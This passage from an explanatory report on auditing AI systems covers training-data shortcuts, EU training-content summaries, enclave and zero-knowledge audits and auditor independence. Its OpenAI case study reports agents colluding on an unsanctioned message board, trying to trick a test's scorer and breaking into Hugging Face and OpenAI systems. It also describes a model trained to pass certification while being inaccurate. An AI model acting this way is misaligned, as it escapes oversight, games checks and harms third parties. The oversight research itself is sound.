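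The data showed which shortcuts were available, but the researchers had to examine the models to learn which ones the models used. Maps of the most influential pixels often highlighted the markers for left and right. When the researchers replaced the marker on one COVID-19 image with a marker from an image without the disease, the model's logit fell from 10.00 to 4.37. This reduced the predicted odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about 280, but the predicted probability was still nearly 99%.

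An auditor needs the images themselves to find some shortcuts, because these do not appear in any table of patients and scanners. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) showed that the contrast and sharpness of an X-ray, which depend on the machine and its settings, can act as shortcuts too.

### Sampling and searching large datasets

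For some questions, a small part of a dataset is enough. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) revisits the problem of cost as a label with a method called AEquity, which compares how easily a model can learn from different groups' data. The researchers drew a sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race, from the available data (3% of the total) and labelled it in turn with total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. They report that samples of this size were enough to identify the least biased label. The test was easier than a real audit in one respect, because they already knew that the cost label was distorted and which alternatives to try.

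The training data of a frontier model are far larger. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) includes a size category for more than 10 trillion tokens of text. A token is a fragment of text, averaging about three-quarters of an English word. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 57,000 years to read 10 trillion tokens.

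An auditor can read a random sample instead, but a sample can easily miss rare material. Suppose an auditor reads 30,000 random documents and finds no patient records. By the rule of three, the share of documents with patient records is probably below 1 in 10,000. Within that limit, a collection of 10 billion documents could still include up to a million with patient records.

A computer search covers all the training data, provided the auditor can specify what to look for. It can find a particular patient's name, a website, or the exact wording of a medical exam question that the developer also uses as a test. It may miss the same question if it has been reworded or translated. An auditor who reports no overlap between the training data and a test should therefore state whether they searched only for exact matches.

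### Why good data do not guarantee a good model

Representative training data appeal to patients, but they don't guarantee that a model will work equally well for every group. A group that makes up 1% of the population will make up about 1% of a representative dataset, which may be too few examples to learn from. Some groups are also harder to diagnose. Pneumonia may be difficult to see in scarred lungs, so a model could miss more cases among patients with scarring even if the data included many of them. If the label is distorted for one group, as cost was, adding more members of that group does not correct it.

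The same data can produce different models, as the COVID-19 images show. DeGrave and colleagues trained a second type of network to alter X-rays so that they looked as if they came from the other class. The network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of COVID-19, as well as the markers and the edges of the images. The data contained both genuine signs and shortcuts, and a model could have used either or both. Auditors can therefore examine the data to learn which groups and shortcuts to test for in the finished model.

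Developers train language models partly by scoring the models' own answers, so some of the training data is created only during training. An auditor who receives only the text the developer collected beforehand will miss this data.

### Datasheets and public summaries

Most outsiders never see the training data and have to rely on a description. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like the ones manufacturers supply with electronic components. The dataset's creators would use it to explain why and how they collected the data, what the dataset contains and what it is suitable for. Verma and colleagues report that developers often regard such documentation as slow, optional work, and that auditors have no standard measures of dataset quality.

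The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the Commission's template. The table compares these summaries with direct access to the data.

| Auditor's question | Datasheet | EU public summary | Direct access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the data come from? | The maker's account | Main public datasets and scraped websites, with little on licensed data | Trace a sample back to its sources |
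| Who is represented? | Whatever the maker counted | Languages, and other characteristics if readily available | Count any group that the records identify |
| What do the labels measure? | Usually a description | No specific question | Re-label a sample |
| Do training and test data overlap? | Perhaps a statement | No question | Search for matches |
| Are there shortcuts? | Only those the maker noticed | No question | Compare labels across sources |

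A datasheet alone would have revealed the cost label, and one that listed the sources of the COVID-19 images would have given a careful reader good reason to worry. But the developer writes the datasheet, and a reader without the data cannot check it. An auditor with direct access still has to confirm that the data are the ones used to train the model on sale, and medical records need protection even from auditors.

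### What the EU template asks for

The template covers every stage of training. Developers have to name each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images. For scraped web material, they describe their crawlers, the period of collection and the kinds of content, and list the top 10% of website domains by volume. Smaller companies may list fewer. Developers also state whether they used their customers' data or the outputs of other AI models, and describe how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

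Developers can keep much of the rest confidential. They give the total amount of text in one of three bands, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a ten-thousandfold range. They do not have to reveal the proportions of the data mix or list individual works. For data licensed from rights holders, they need only say that they have licences and what types of content these cover. They have to name other private datasets only if these are already publicly known. The European Commission says these gaps are needed to protect trade secrets. The summary omits much of what a safety auditor would want, but it is mainly meant to help people such as copyright holders exercise their legal rights.

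The obligation took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce it for another year. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only very brief descriptions of the data for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3, both released during that year. The first disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic under a similar California law were also very general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

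*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI in January 2026. It found four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft, and scored all five on up to 242 points covering transparency and usefulness. The Swiss model Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document got 33% and 25%. Where Microsoft should have said whether it used public data in training, it wrote that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

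A developer can get a high score even if readers learn little about its data. Bria AI scored 87% and 95% for a model trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about licensed data. Blankvoort and colleagues measured how well developers had completed the form, and had no access to the data to check the answers.

More developers have published summaries since then. When enforcement began in August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* included summaries from Google, Anthropic and Mistral, although the researchers had found them almost by accident. The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, and the lab still finds vague and incomplete answers in them.

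The AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to provide a proper summary of its training data. But it will not check whether a developer trained on particular works, so someone who suspects that a summary leaves out their medical records or their book will need another way to find out.

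## Can auditors check a system without exposing its secrets?

An author who suspects that a developer trained a model on her book could ask an independent expert to search the training data, but the developer would have to give the expert access. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) point out that the expert would need rare technical skill, strong security and the trust of both sides. They doubt that many such experts exist and propose using mathematical proofs instead. Other researchers would still use an expert but limit what can leave the developer's computers.

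### Whose secrets are at risk

A leak of a model's weights could give a competitor the result of years of work. The leak can't be undone, which is especially serious if the model has dangerous abilities. Training data and design records are also valuable to competitors. These are reasonable grounds for secrecy, although secrecy can also hide faults.

Hospitals have to protect the patient records that an auditor needs for testing. Removing names is not always enough, since a patient's age, hospital and rare disease may together identify them.

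Auditors need to keep their test cases from developers who might train on them. Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, notes that auditors who run private tests on a company's servers have only the company's promise not to keep the data. In November 2026 the security firm Dragos reported evidence of privacy failures at several companies that run AI models for customers, some involving requests the companies were not supposed to store.

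### On-site work, restricted interfaces and enclaves

The simplest arrangement is for auditors to work in the company's offices under a confidentiality agreement, as the three researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents did. Auditors may see nearly everything but cannot take copies away, so the public has to rely on their account.

Under structured access, the auditor works through an interface that permits some operations and blocks others. The auditor of the pneumonia model might send 2,000 X-rays and use the interface to train a probe on one layer's activations. The interface would return the probe's score but never the model's weights. The company decides which operations to permit and can usually see every request, including the auditor's test cases.

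A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an area of a computer that other software on the machine cannot read. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype that runs safety tests in enclaves, for cases where the developer and the auditor do not trust each other. Both sides first approve the test program. The chip loads it, calculates a fingerprint of it, and signs the fingerprint with a key from the manufacturer. Both sides then check the signature from a distance, a step called remote attestation. After that, the developer sends the encrypted weights, the auditor sends the encrypted X-rays, and the program releases only the agreed results.

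Enclaves can also support white-box work. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) proposes 72-hour enclave audits that would report how well a probe performs and how much the model changes when the auditor disables part of it.

Everyone involved has to trust the chip's manufacturer. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA's security document for its H100 chip excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the chip's protections. An auditor might therefore object to using a machine in the developer's building.

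| Arrangement | What the auditor learns | What the developer learns about the test | Whom the public has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site work | Whatever the company shows, perhaps including the weights | Usually everything | The auditor and the company |
| Structured access | Answers to permitted requests | Usually everything | The auditor and the company |
| Enclave | The agreed results | The agreed results | The chip maker and those who checked the test program |
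| Zero-knowledge proof | The agreed results and the network's layout | Everything | Those who chose the test and checked the proof software |

None of these arrangements protects a secret that the results reveal. If an auditor counts pneumonia cases and gets 31 of 100 patients, then repeats the count without one 84-year-old man and gets 30 of 99, the auditor has learned that he had pneumonia. Someone therefore has to review the auditor's questions as well as the technology.

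### A zero-knowledge audit, step by step

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' system, ZkAudit, uses such proofs to let a developer show what a test found while hiding the weights and the training data. For the pneumonia model, it would work like this:

1. **Commit to the data.** The developer publishes a hash of each training example. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing one pixel of an X-ray changes its hash, and nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash, so the developer cannot swap the data later. Secret random characters, mixed in beforehand, stop outsiders from confirming guesses about the contents.
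2. **Prove the training.** The developer trains the model on the examples in a random order that it cannot choose, because a carefully chosen order could plant hidden behaviour. It proves that each update to the weights follows from the previous weights and the committed data, then publishes the proofs and a hash of the final weights.
3. **Run the agreed test.** The auditor sends a function *F*, and the developer calculates *F*(data, weights). *F* might count the women in the training data, or run 1,000 new X-rays through the model and count the misses.
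4. **Prove the result.** The developer publishes the result with a proof that it ran *F* correctly on the data and weights it had committed to.
5. **Verify the proof.** Anyone can check the proof without seeing the data or the weights. In ZkAudit's experiments, checking a proof of one training step took about 10 milliseconds.

Checking is quick because software can rewrite a long calculation as a claim that two polynomials are equal. If the developer cheated at any step, the polynomials differ. Two different polynomials of degree *d* have the same value at no more than *d* points, so a verifier who compares them at one point, chosen at random from *q* possibilities, misses the cheating with probability at most:

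*d* / *q*

If *d* is one billion and *q* is 10^37, that is 1 in 10^28. Real systems have other sources of error, but their designers can keep these extremely small too.

ZkAudit protects the developer's secrets better than the auditor's. The developer has to run *F*, so it sees the test X-rays and could train the next version on them. An auditor who wants to reuse the test would do better with an enclave.

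### What the proofs cost

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried several audits on small models. One checked whether a film recommender ranked a film lower than it should. The number of samples needed for such an estimate comes from a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality:

*n* = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the margin of error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With δ at 10%, a margin of 5 percentage points takes 600 samples, and the audit cost $0.42. A margin of 1 point takes 14,979 samples, and that audit cost $10.59.

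Comparing a copyright holder's work with 1,020 training photographs cost $108, about 10 cents per photograph. The most expensive audit cost $8,456 because it involved training the recommender twice to measure the effect of a change.

Until recently, proofs were impractical for large language models. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still called them "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of parameters. But in August the company Attestable published early results for a 31-billion-parameter model, and in November Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which Anthropic and its collaborators tested on Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove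 which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

The table compares FlashProve and Attestable's system with two others, described in *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026).

| System | Model | Tokens processed per second | Time to check a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 1.4 | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 53 to 77 | 0.2 to 0.6 seconds |
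| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 41 to 65 | 19 seconds for a 4,096-token proof |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 110 | 17 seconds |

The systems ran on different hardware and do not all prove the same thing. A Sable proof covers every token of a reply, but it is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof confirms only the next token after a stretch of text.

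Sable costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, so proving the answers to 1,000 test questions of that length would cost about $64, which is affordable for an audit. Proving every reply in ordinary use would be harder to afford, since FlashProve requires 72 to 94 times as much computation as running the model normally, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

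These systems prove what a model did with an input, but not how the model was trained. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proofs of training as substantially harder, and Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report that recent policy analyses consider them impractical at the scale of frontier models. A frontier developer could therefore prove a test result today, but not yet prove to the author that her book was absent from the training data.

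### Is the inspected model the one in use?

A developer could submit a carefully built model for audit and sell a cheaper one. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) calls a version of this problem "fairness noncompliance", meaning that a company might not use the fair model in practice. Ordinary logs would not show the switch, because they record use of the service but not which weights produced the answer.

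The weights are also only part of the system. *VeriLLM* (2025) warns that storing numbers less precisely, removing parts of a network or editing users' prompts can subtly change a model's outputs. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, adds to this list the provider's hidden instructions and the amount of reasoning the provider lets the model do.

If the pneumonia model runs on a hospital's own computers and the developer gives the hospital access to the files, the hospital can calculate their hashes and compare them with those in the audit report. If the model runs on the developer's servers, an enclave could attest to the files it has loaded, or the developer could prove that the model's replies came from the weights the developer had committed to. The auditor would also ask for proof that the test answers came from the same weights.

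Spot checks would reduce the computing needed for proofs. The provider would sign and store every reply, and the auditor would later choose some at random for the provider to prove. If the provider had used a cheaper model for 1% of replies, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At FlashProve's level of overhead, proving one reply in 1,000 would add roughly 7% to 9% to the provider's computing.

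These proofs require exact whole-number arithmetic, which is a practical obstacle. Companies normally run models with rounded decimals, and the results can vary slightly with the hardware and the number of simultaneous users. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original on the most likely next token in only 86.3% of positions, so the provider would have to serve that version to customers and the auditor would have to test it. Song is trying to prove ordinary operation instead, but the fullest results so far are for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

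### A certificate for one version

A certificate for the pneumonia model might contain the following:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Pneumonia model, version 3.1 |
| Hash of the weights | 8f2c…a417 |
| Hash of the other software and settings | 51be…09d3 |
| Display threshold | Probability above 0.5 |
| Claim tested | Misses no more than 8% of pneumonia cases in adults |
| Result | 50 misses in 1,000 cases (95% interval: 4% to 6.5%) |
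| Not tested | Children; portable scanners |
| Ends | When either hash changes, or after 12 months |

The settings matter because a hospital can change what doctors see without altering the weights. If it raised the warning threshold to 0.7, an X-ray with a probability of 0.55 would no longer produce a warning. A certificate that recorded only the hash of the weights would still appear to apply.

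Hashes can also be too strict. Saving the weights in a slightly different format changes the hash, even if every diagnosis stays the same. Epic lets hospitals retrain its newer sepsis model on their own patients. Each retrained model has a different hash, so one hospital's certificate would not cover another's model.

After an update, the old finding is still true of the old version. How far it applies to the new one depends on how similarly the two behave, and an auditor can investigate this by running both on the same cases. Version 3.2 might miss 45 of the 1,000 cases instead of 50, because it corrects 17 old misses but introduces 12 new ones. If ten of the new misses came from one make of scanner, a hospital with that scanner might sensibly keep version 3.1, even though version 3.2 misses fewer cases overall. The comparison is less informative if the developer had access to the test cases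 while preparing the update.

The 12-month limit is there because accuracy can drift even when both hashes still match.

### When a valid proof misleads

Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that technical verification can lead people to trust the wrong things. Before researchers can verify a claim with cryptography or statistics, they have to turn a complicated governance problem into something a computer can check. Paris and colleagues contend that this translation rests on unexamined assumptions, that these assumptions introduce systematic fallacies into existing methods, and that dishonest developers can exploit the loopholes.

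Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a serious loophole of this kind in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*. They showed that many cryptographic schemes certify a model only on a fixed set of audit cases. By manipulating the training data, they produced a model that was certified as over 99% accurate on those cases but was under 30% accurate on new cases of the same kind. A hospital that relied on the proof, which was valid, would have bought a dangerous product.

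A proof can also establish the wrong property, even when the developer is honest. The developer of the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could have proved that it predicted costs well without revealing any records, but the proof would not have exposed the algorithm's racial bias. In one ZkAudit experiment, a model for distinguishing 23 skin diseases was right only 38.5% of the time, so valid proofs of its training would not make it useful to a dermatologist.

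Sometimes the mathematics behind a certificate does not quite match the claim it is meant to prove. *Azkaban* (Baluta, 2026) found that earlier zero-knowledge certificates of properties such as fairness could be wrong because their designers had overlooked rounding errors. Software is another weak point. FlashProve's developers wrote computer-checked proofs of their protocol's main guarantees, but they do not promise that the protocol is the same in the proofs, the paper and the running code.

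ZkAudit does not detect false data either. A developer could commit to X-rays with wrong diagnoses and then correctly prove that it had trained on them. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not protect against manipulated data and that a full audit would also have to verify where the data came from.

Defenders of these methods concede much of this. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) accepts that a certificate proves only the formal statement someone wrote, and leaves the gap between that statement and the real aim to governance. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) separates integrity, which cryptography can guarantee, from truthfulness, which requires outside validation. On this view, proofs give auditors a minimum to build on. Some loopholes can also be fixed, and Luck and colleagues present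 a design that they prove closes the one they found.

Proofs can prevent some kinds of cheating, as the defenders say. Suppose that, of the 40 unsound systems that the strict auditor passed in the earlier example, 20 got through because their developers swapped the model or falsified the results. Proofs could have exposed those. The other 20 passed because the test missed their faults, so they would still pass, now with valid proofs.

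Paris and colleagues' warning applies most directly to those 20. The proof shows only that the developer reported the test result honestly, but a buyer may take it as evidence that the system is safe. The risk is greater if the developer chose the test, since it could pick an easy one and advertise the proof. Cryptography can remove the public's need to trust the developer's arithmetic, but somebody still has to choose a test that a bad system would fail.

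## Why should anyone believe the auditor?

An auditor may choose a test that a bad system would fail, or an easier one that the client is sure to pass. Outsiders usually see only the result. In the earlier example, the strict auditor's certificate would look the same as the lenient auditor's. Facts about the audit, such as who paid for it and who controlled the final text, are among the few clues to whether the auditor was strict or lenient.

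### Conditions for a credible finding

A finding is credible if the auditor had no strong reason to favour the client, knew how to do the work, could ask the questions that mattered and saw enough to answer them. The auditor also needs the right to publish the answers, and something to lose if they are wrong. An audit can fail any of these conditions and still produce a professional-looking report, as the table shows for the pneumonia model.

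| Condition | How a report can appear without it |
|---|---|
| Independence from the client | The developer pays the auditor and decides each year whether to renew the contract |
| Competence | The team knows data security but has nobody who can read an X-ray |
| Freedom to choose questions | The contract covers overall accuracy and rules out a breakdown by scanner |
| Sufficient access | The developer picks the 1,000 test images |
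| Right to publish | The developer removes the paragraph about missed cases |
| Consequences for failure | The model goes on to miss hundreds of cases, and the auditor keeps all its clients |

Every sentence in such a report could be true. The reader would be misled by what the auditor never examined or could not print.

Even strict auditors become less informative if a developer can shop around. Suppose the developer of an unsound model hires one auditor after another until one of them passes it, and never mentions the others. If each auditor passes 20% of unsound systems and their mistakes are independent, the chance of getting at least one pass from *k* auditors is:

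1 − 0.8^*k*

A developer that takes an unsound system to three auditors has a 49% chance of getting it certified by at least one. If every developer tried three auditors in the earlier market, where 80% of systems were sound, the probability that a certified system was sound would fall from 95% to 89%. With ten auditors it would fall to 82%, slightly worse than with the lenient auditor alone. Real auditors probably make similar mistakes to one another, so extra attempts would help a bad developer less than these calculations assume. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

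A client's right to block publication does a different kind of harm by hiding failures from the public. If the strict auditor examined 1,000 systems once each and the developers suppressed every bad report, the public would see the 800 passes, 95% of them deserved, but not the 200 failures, 160 of which concerned unsound systems. A hospital already using one of those 160 systems would get no warning. An auditor who knows the client can block a report may also soften it to get it published, which would make the passes less reliable too.

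### Six days inside OpenAI

Two investigations of frontier developers in 2026 met these conditions to different degrees. The first concerned the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were using a shared message board. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn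 how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

The researchers took no payment from OpenAI, but it gave them free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000. OpenAI at first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which its staff had found by searching for signs of intrusion. It then invited the researchers back twice and gave them a larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. The researchers say the extra visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report significantly. If they had stopped after two days, they could still have published a report, and readers would have had little way of knowing what it lacked.

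They also tested whether the data were complete by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. This partly solves the completeness problem, but OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

Nobody could have read all this material in six days, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The researchers gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, even though this OpenAI model was behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. These analysts made errors that the researchers did not catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that some of the analysts had lied.

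OpenAI and the researchers had agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they worked together and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last one. The agreement left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. It also left out two things OpenAI had disclosed elsewhere: agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and they went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, when the period under investigation ended.

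A reader of the public report can therefore be fairly confident about what the agents did in one week of July, and somewhat less confident about why. The report does not show that such behaviour is rare or that OpenAI has fixed the problem. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's own 37-page report came out on the same day as the researchers' 91-page one. The researchers had not seen OpenAI's report before it was published, though a hurried reader might have assumed that they had checked it.

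OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. The researchers stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. One of the gaps they noted concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model in the attack, which an outsider would want to know to understand where the behaviour came from.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In the second case, Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training,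 and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

They were also not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk, which limits how much their agreement should reassure anyone. Suppose a reader starts out 80% sure that the risk is low, and thinks that the reviewers would agree with Anthropic 90% of the time if it was low and 60% of the time if it was not. After hearing that they agreed, the reader should be:

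(0.90 × 0.80) / (0.90 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.20) ≈ 86% sure

The reviewers' reasoning is more useful than their verdict because it shows how long the verdict is likely to hold. If the risk was low because training had given the models good aims, the next model might be safe for the same reason, but if it was low because the models' capabilities were limited, the risk may rise with the next release.

The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the review learn this, but they can't judge how serious the examples were.

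Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on the internal report, so they assessed Anthropic's account of its evidence and ran no tests of their own. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing.

METR got much deeper access soon afterwards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". The first results came out on 5 November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. A companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic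 in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

| Report | What the evaluators saw | What the company could remove | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI incident, August | About 1,300 transcripts and the message board | Non-public information | Some details, including how OpenAI trained the main model |
| Anthropic misalignment review, October | The internal risk report | Anything, including the whole review | Nothing |
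| Anthropic research assessment, November | The internal risk report and extensive other private data | Non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Deeper access gave Anthropic's evaluators better evidence, but the public saw less of it. Anthropic said it redacted information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR was free to state that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

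People might hesitate to believe an auditor. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants, who generally may not audit people they have lived with or dated. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and, more importantly, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

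METR has repeatedly published criticism that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed, which is some evidence of its independence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and agreed that the risk of a model automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low, but said the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this. But METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion in all three reviews. It might have done so because the risk really was low, or because it was reluctant to break with the company. The public cannot easily tell which until METR disagrees with a developer about something that would be expensive to change.

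### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Financial auditors have worked under similar pressures for much longer. In the United States, a company that sells shares to the public must have its accounts audited, and the company pays the auditor. The investors who rely on the audit have little say in this arrangement.

The best-known failure of this arrangement is Arthur Andersen's auditing of the energy company Enron, which used partnerships to hide debts and inflate profits. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, such as consulting. Early in 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. One of the firm's accounting experts had objected to some of Enron's methods, and Andersen took him off the account after Enron complained about him.

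Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. By then, staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had destroyed large numbers of Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm. Andersen had plenty of competent people and full access to Enron's books, but it lacked independence, and the real prospect of ruin did not stop its partners from taking the risk.

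Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, or PCAOB, to inspect and discipline audit firms. The same law banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It made the lead partner on each audit step aside after five years and imposed a one-year wait before a member of the audit team could take a top financial job at the client. Independent directors now choose the auditor and set the fee, but the company still pays it.

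In 2023, PCAOB inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. An investor reading one of those audit reports would have seen no sign of the problem. The inspectors tend to pick risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct.

The accounting scholar Michael Power, who described the "regress of mistrust", doubts that more oversight solves this problem. In *The Audit Society* (1997) he argues that auditing often reassures people more reliably than it informs them. Checking an organisation's work directly is hard and expensive, so auditors tend to check its systems for controlling that work. The organisation responds by creating procedures and records that are easy to audit. When a scandal follows, people usually demand more auditing and seldom ask whether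 auditing could have detected the problem.

This could easily happen with the pneumonia model. An auditor might confirm that the developer has a written policy on bias, a committee that meets every quarter and a signed form for each release, without ever running an X-ray through the model. The hospital would feel reassured but know no more than before about the cases the model misses. Similarly, a frontier developer could pass an audit of whether it followed its own safety policy, even if the policy was weak.

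Power's argument is weaker against audits that test the system directly. If an auditor publishes how many cases the system missed in 1,000 new X-rays, the hospital can use that result. Checking procedures has some value too, since a developer with no process for handling complaints will probably be slow to notice a fault. But procedures are cheaper to audit than results, so clients and busy auditors will tend to prefer checking procedures.

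### Where the comparison with accounting breaks down

Accountants have detailed rules for what counts as revenue or debt. They can disagree about hard cases, but they can usually say what a correct set of accounts would look like. Auditors of frontier models have nothing comparable. Writing in a personal capacity a month after the OpenAI investigation, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

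Cotra concludes that outside evaluators should for now spend less effort on verifying claims and more on producing evidence, much as scientists do. She thinks they should publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and tell which evaluators are competent. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators not to lie, but would depend much less on their judgment. But evaluators need the company's permission to publish. The November reports on Anthropic fell well short of this ideal, even though METR's policy favours openness.

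Medicine is closer to accounting in this respect. Two competent auditors could test the claim "misses no more than 8% of pneumonia cases in adults" in much the same way. A hospital can also find out later that the auditor was wrong, because patients with missed pneumonia usually get worse and come back. Mistakes in financial audits often come to light too, when the company runs out of money. But an auditor who wrongly judges the risk of a catastrophe to be low may appear to be right for years, and the catastrophe that reveals the mistake could be too severe for anyone to learn from.

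Financial accounts also describe a year that has already ended. The auditor of an AI system mostly tries to predict how it will behave with new patients or users, and the developer may change the system a week after the audit.

Financial auditors also have more legal backing. Enron could have replaced Andersen, but it could not have stayed listed on the stock exchange without an auditor. OpenAI and Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, though some laws now require certain outside audits. In a passage that Gyges quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. The comparison fails on the main point because a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

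In one respect, METR is more independent than Andersen was. It took no fee from OpenAI, so it had no revenue to lose by criticising the company. But it could still lose access. Because there are only a few frontier developers, an evaluator shut out by one would lose much of what it evaluates.

### Proposed remedies and their costs

Most proposals are meant to reduce the developer's influence over the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a US federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers who opt in and decide which auditor examines which company. A developer could then neither choose a lenient auditor nor reward one with more work. Brundage and colleagues also see an urgent need for alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors.

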